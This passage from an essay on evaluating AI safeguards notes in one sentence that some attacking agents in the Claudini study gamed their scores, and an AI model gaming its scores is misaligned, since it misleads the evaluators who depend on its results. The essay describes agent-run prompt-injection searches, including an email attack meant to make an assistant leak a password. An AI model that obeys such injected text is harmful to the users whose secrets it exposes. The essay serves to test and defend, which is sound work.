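> From 2 to 9 November 2026, the security team tested release 4.2 of the assistant against an attacker who can send the user one email and knows how the filter works, but cannot access the model's weights. A coding agent (model and version in the appendix) started from 40 published injection methods and used 20,000 queries to improve them on 100 practice tasks. The team then froze the best attack program and ran it once on each of 300 new tasks, drawn at random from the same pool. An attack succeeded if the mail server's log showed a planted password going to an outside address. No attack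 succeeded with the filter on, while the same program succeeded on 61% of the tasks with the filter off. With 95% confidence, the program's success rate with the filter on is below about 1% per attempt on tasks like these. The team did not test human attackers, other generators or repeated attempts on a task.

Without the 61%, a reader can't tell whether the filter was strong or the attack was weak. The seed library and the budget also matter, because the agents in *Claudini* did much worse without a library of published methods, and AutoRISE had almost no success against its best-defended targets for the first 100 rounds. If a language model had judged the attacks, the report would also need that model's error rates on answers from this test.

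When some attacks succeed, the report should give the success rate, the number of types found, and how many types appeared exactly once and how many exactly twice. These figures describe the system before any repairs. A company that fixes all 30 known types can't claim that only 6% of the original risk remains, because an attacker will concentrate on whatever still works and the repairs may have created new weaknesses.

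The claim should also include conditions for when it expires. The team should retest after any change to the model, the filter, or the assistant's tools or permissions, and when somebody publishes a new family of attacks or a clearly stronger attacking model comes out. A fixed retest date is a useful backstop. Running the old attack program alongside the new one shows whether a worse result comes from a weaker defence or a better attacker.

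### Agent-run attacks as a minimum test

Panfilov and colleagues propose that autoresearch, in which a coding agent develops attacks by experiment, should be the minimum that any new defence has to withstand before anyone believes its robustness claims. Researchers already accept that they should test a defence with attacks adapted to it, but many still do this badly. An agent can now do much of the work, so a lack of time or attack expertise is no longer a good excuse. Panfilov and colleagues also ask people who publish new attacks to compare them with older attacks that an agent has tuned.

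The proposal sets a necessary condition. Failing the test would disprove a claim of robustness, but passing would not prove one.

Cost is a fairly weak objection, because searches like those in *Claudini* and AutoRISE are cheap. The cost rises if the tester uses several agents, has people read the successful attacks and repeats everything after each update. A reasonable compromise is to run a new search for major releases and replay the saved attack programs for minor ones.

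Repeatability is a more serious problem. When Panfilov and colleagues ran the search against OpenAI's safety classifier twice, the agent produced two very different attack programs that did about equally well. Two runs are too few to show how much luck matters. Companies also withdraw old models, so a later tester may be unable to repeat the search. The later tester can still rerun the resulting attack program if the first tester saved the code, settings and random seeds. Rerunning it is enough to check that a defence failed, but it doesn't help much with a defence that passed, because another search might have found a better attack.

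The result also depends on the agent, which is probably the proposal's biggest weakness. Claude and Kimi K2.6 developed far better attacks than GLM-5.1 on the same task, so a company could pass by choosing a weak agent. To prevent this, whoever sets the test could require the agent to break a few defences with known weaknesses first, within the same budget. Somebody also has to read the logs, since some of the agents in *Claudini* gamed their scores.

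All the attack programs that agents developed in *Claudini* need the target's gradients. Agents in other systems have developed attacks without gradients, but the search method that works best against a chatbot may be useless against a design that restricts an agent's actions. A minimum test would therefore have to specify a search space for each kind of defence. Developers would also start to prepare for the test, as they have for fixed attack lists, so its attacking agents and seed libraries would need regular updates.

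The last objection is that publishing the attacks helps criminals. Panfilov and colleagues released all of their attacks and the code. They argue that the attacks are not dramatically stronger than earlier ones, that they require access to a model's weights, and that keeping weaknesses secret mainly helps the attackers who would find them anyway. Their argument is more convincing for hosted models than for open-weight ones. Anyone can download an open-weight safety classifier and attack it with gradients, and its developer can't repair the copies that people already have.

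The minimum test doesn't require publishing the attacks. Testers can report the method and results, give the working attacks to the developer, and let an independent reviewer run them. This would make the result harder for other researchers to check, but that seems acceptable when the attacks still work on systems in use.

### Official guidance

Official guidance has been broader than this proposal and less specific about how to search for attacks. In early 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. The institute asks developers to state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify the overall conclusion. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, published advice on testing whether attackers can hijack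 AI agents. It recommended using adaptive attacks, reporting results separately for different attacker goals, and repeating attempts.

Both documents are voluntary and more than a year older than *Claudini*, so they don't settle whether a coding agent should run the search. Either body may have updated its advice since. A developer could follow the UK principles using only human testers, but would still have to argue that the evidence was sufficient. An agent-run search would fit well into that evidence, and conditions for retesting would belong in the plan for reassessment. Following NIST's advice on repeated attempts would also improve the email assistant's report, which covers only one attempt per task.
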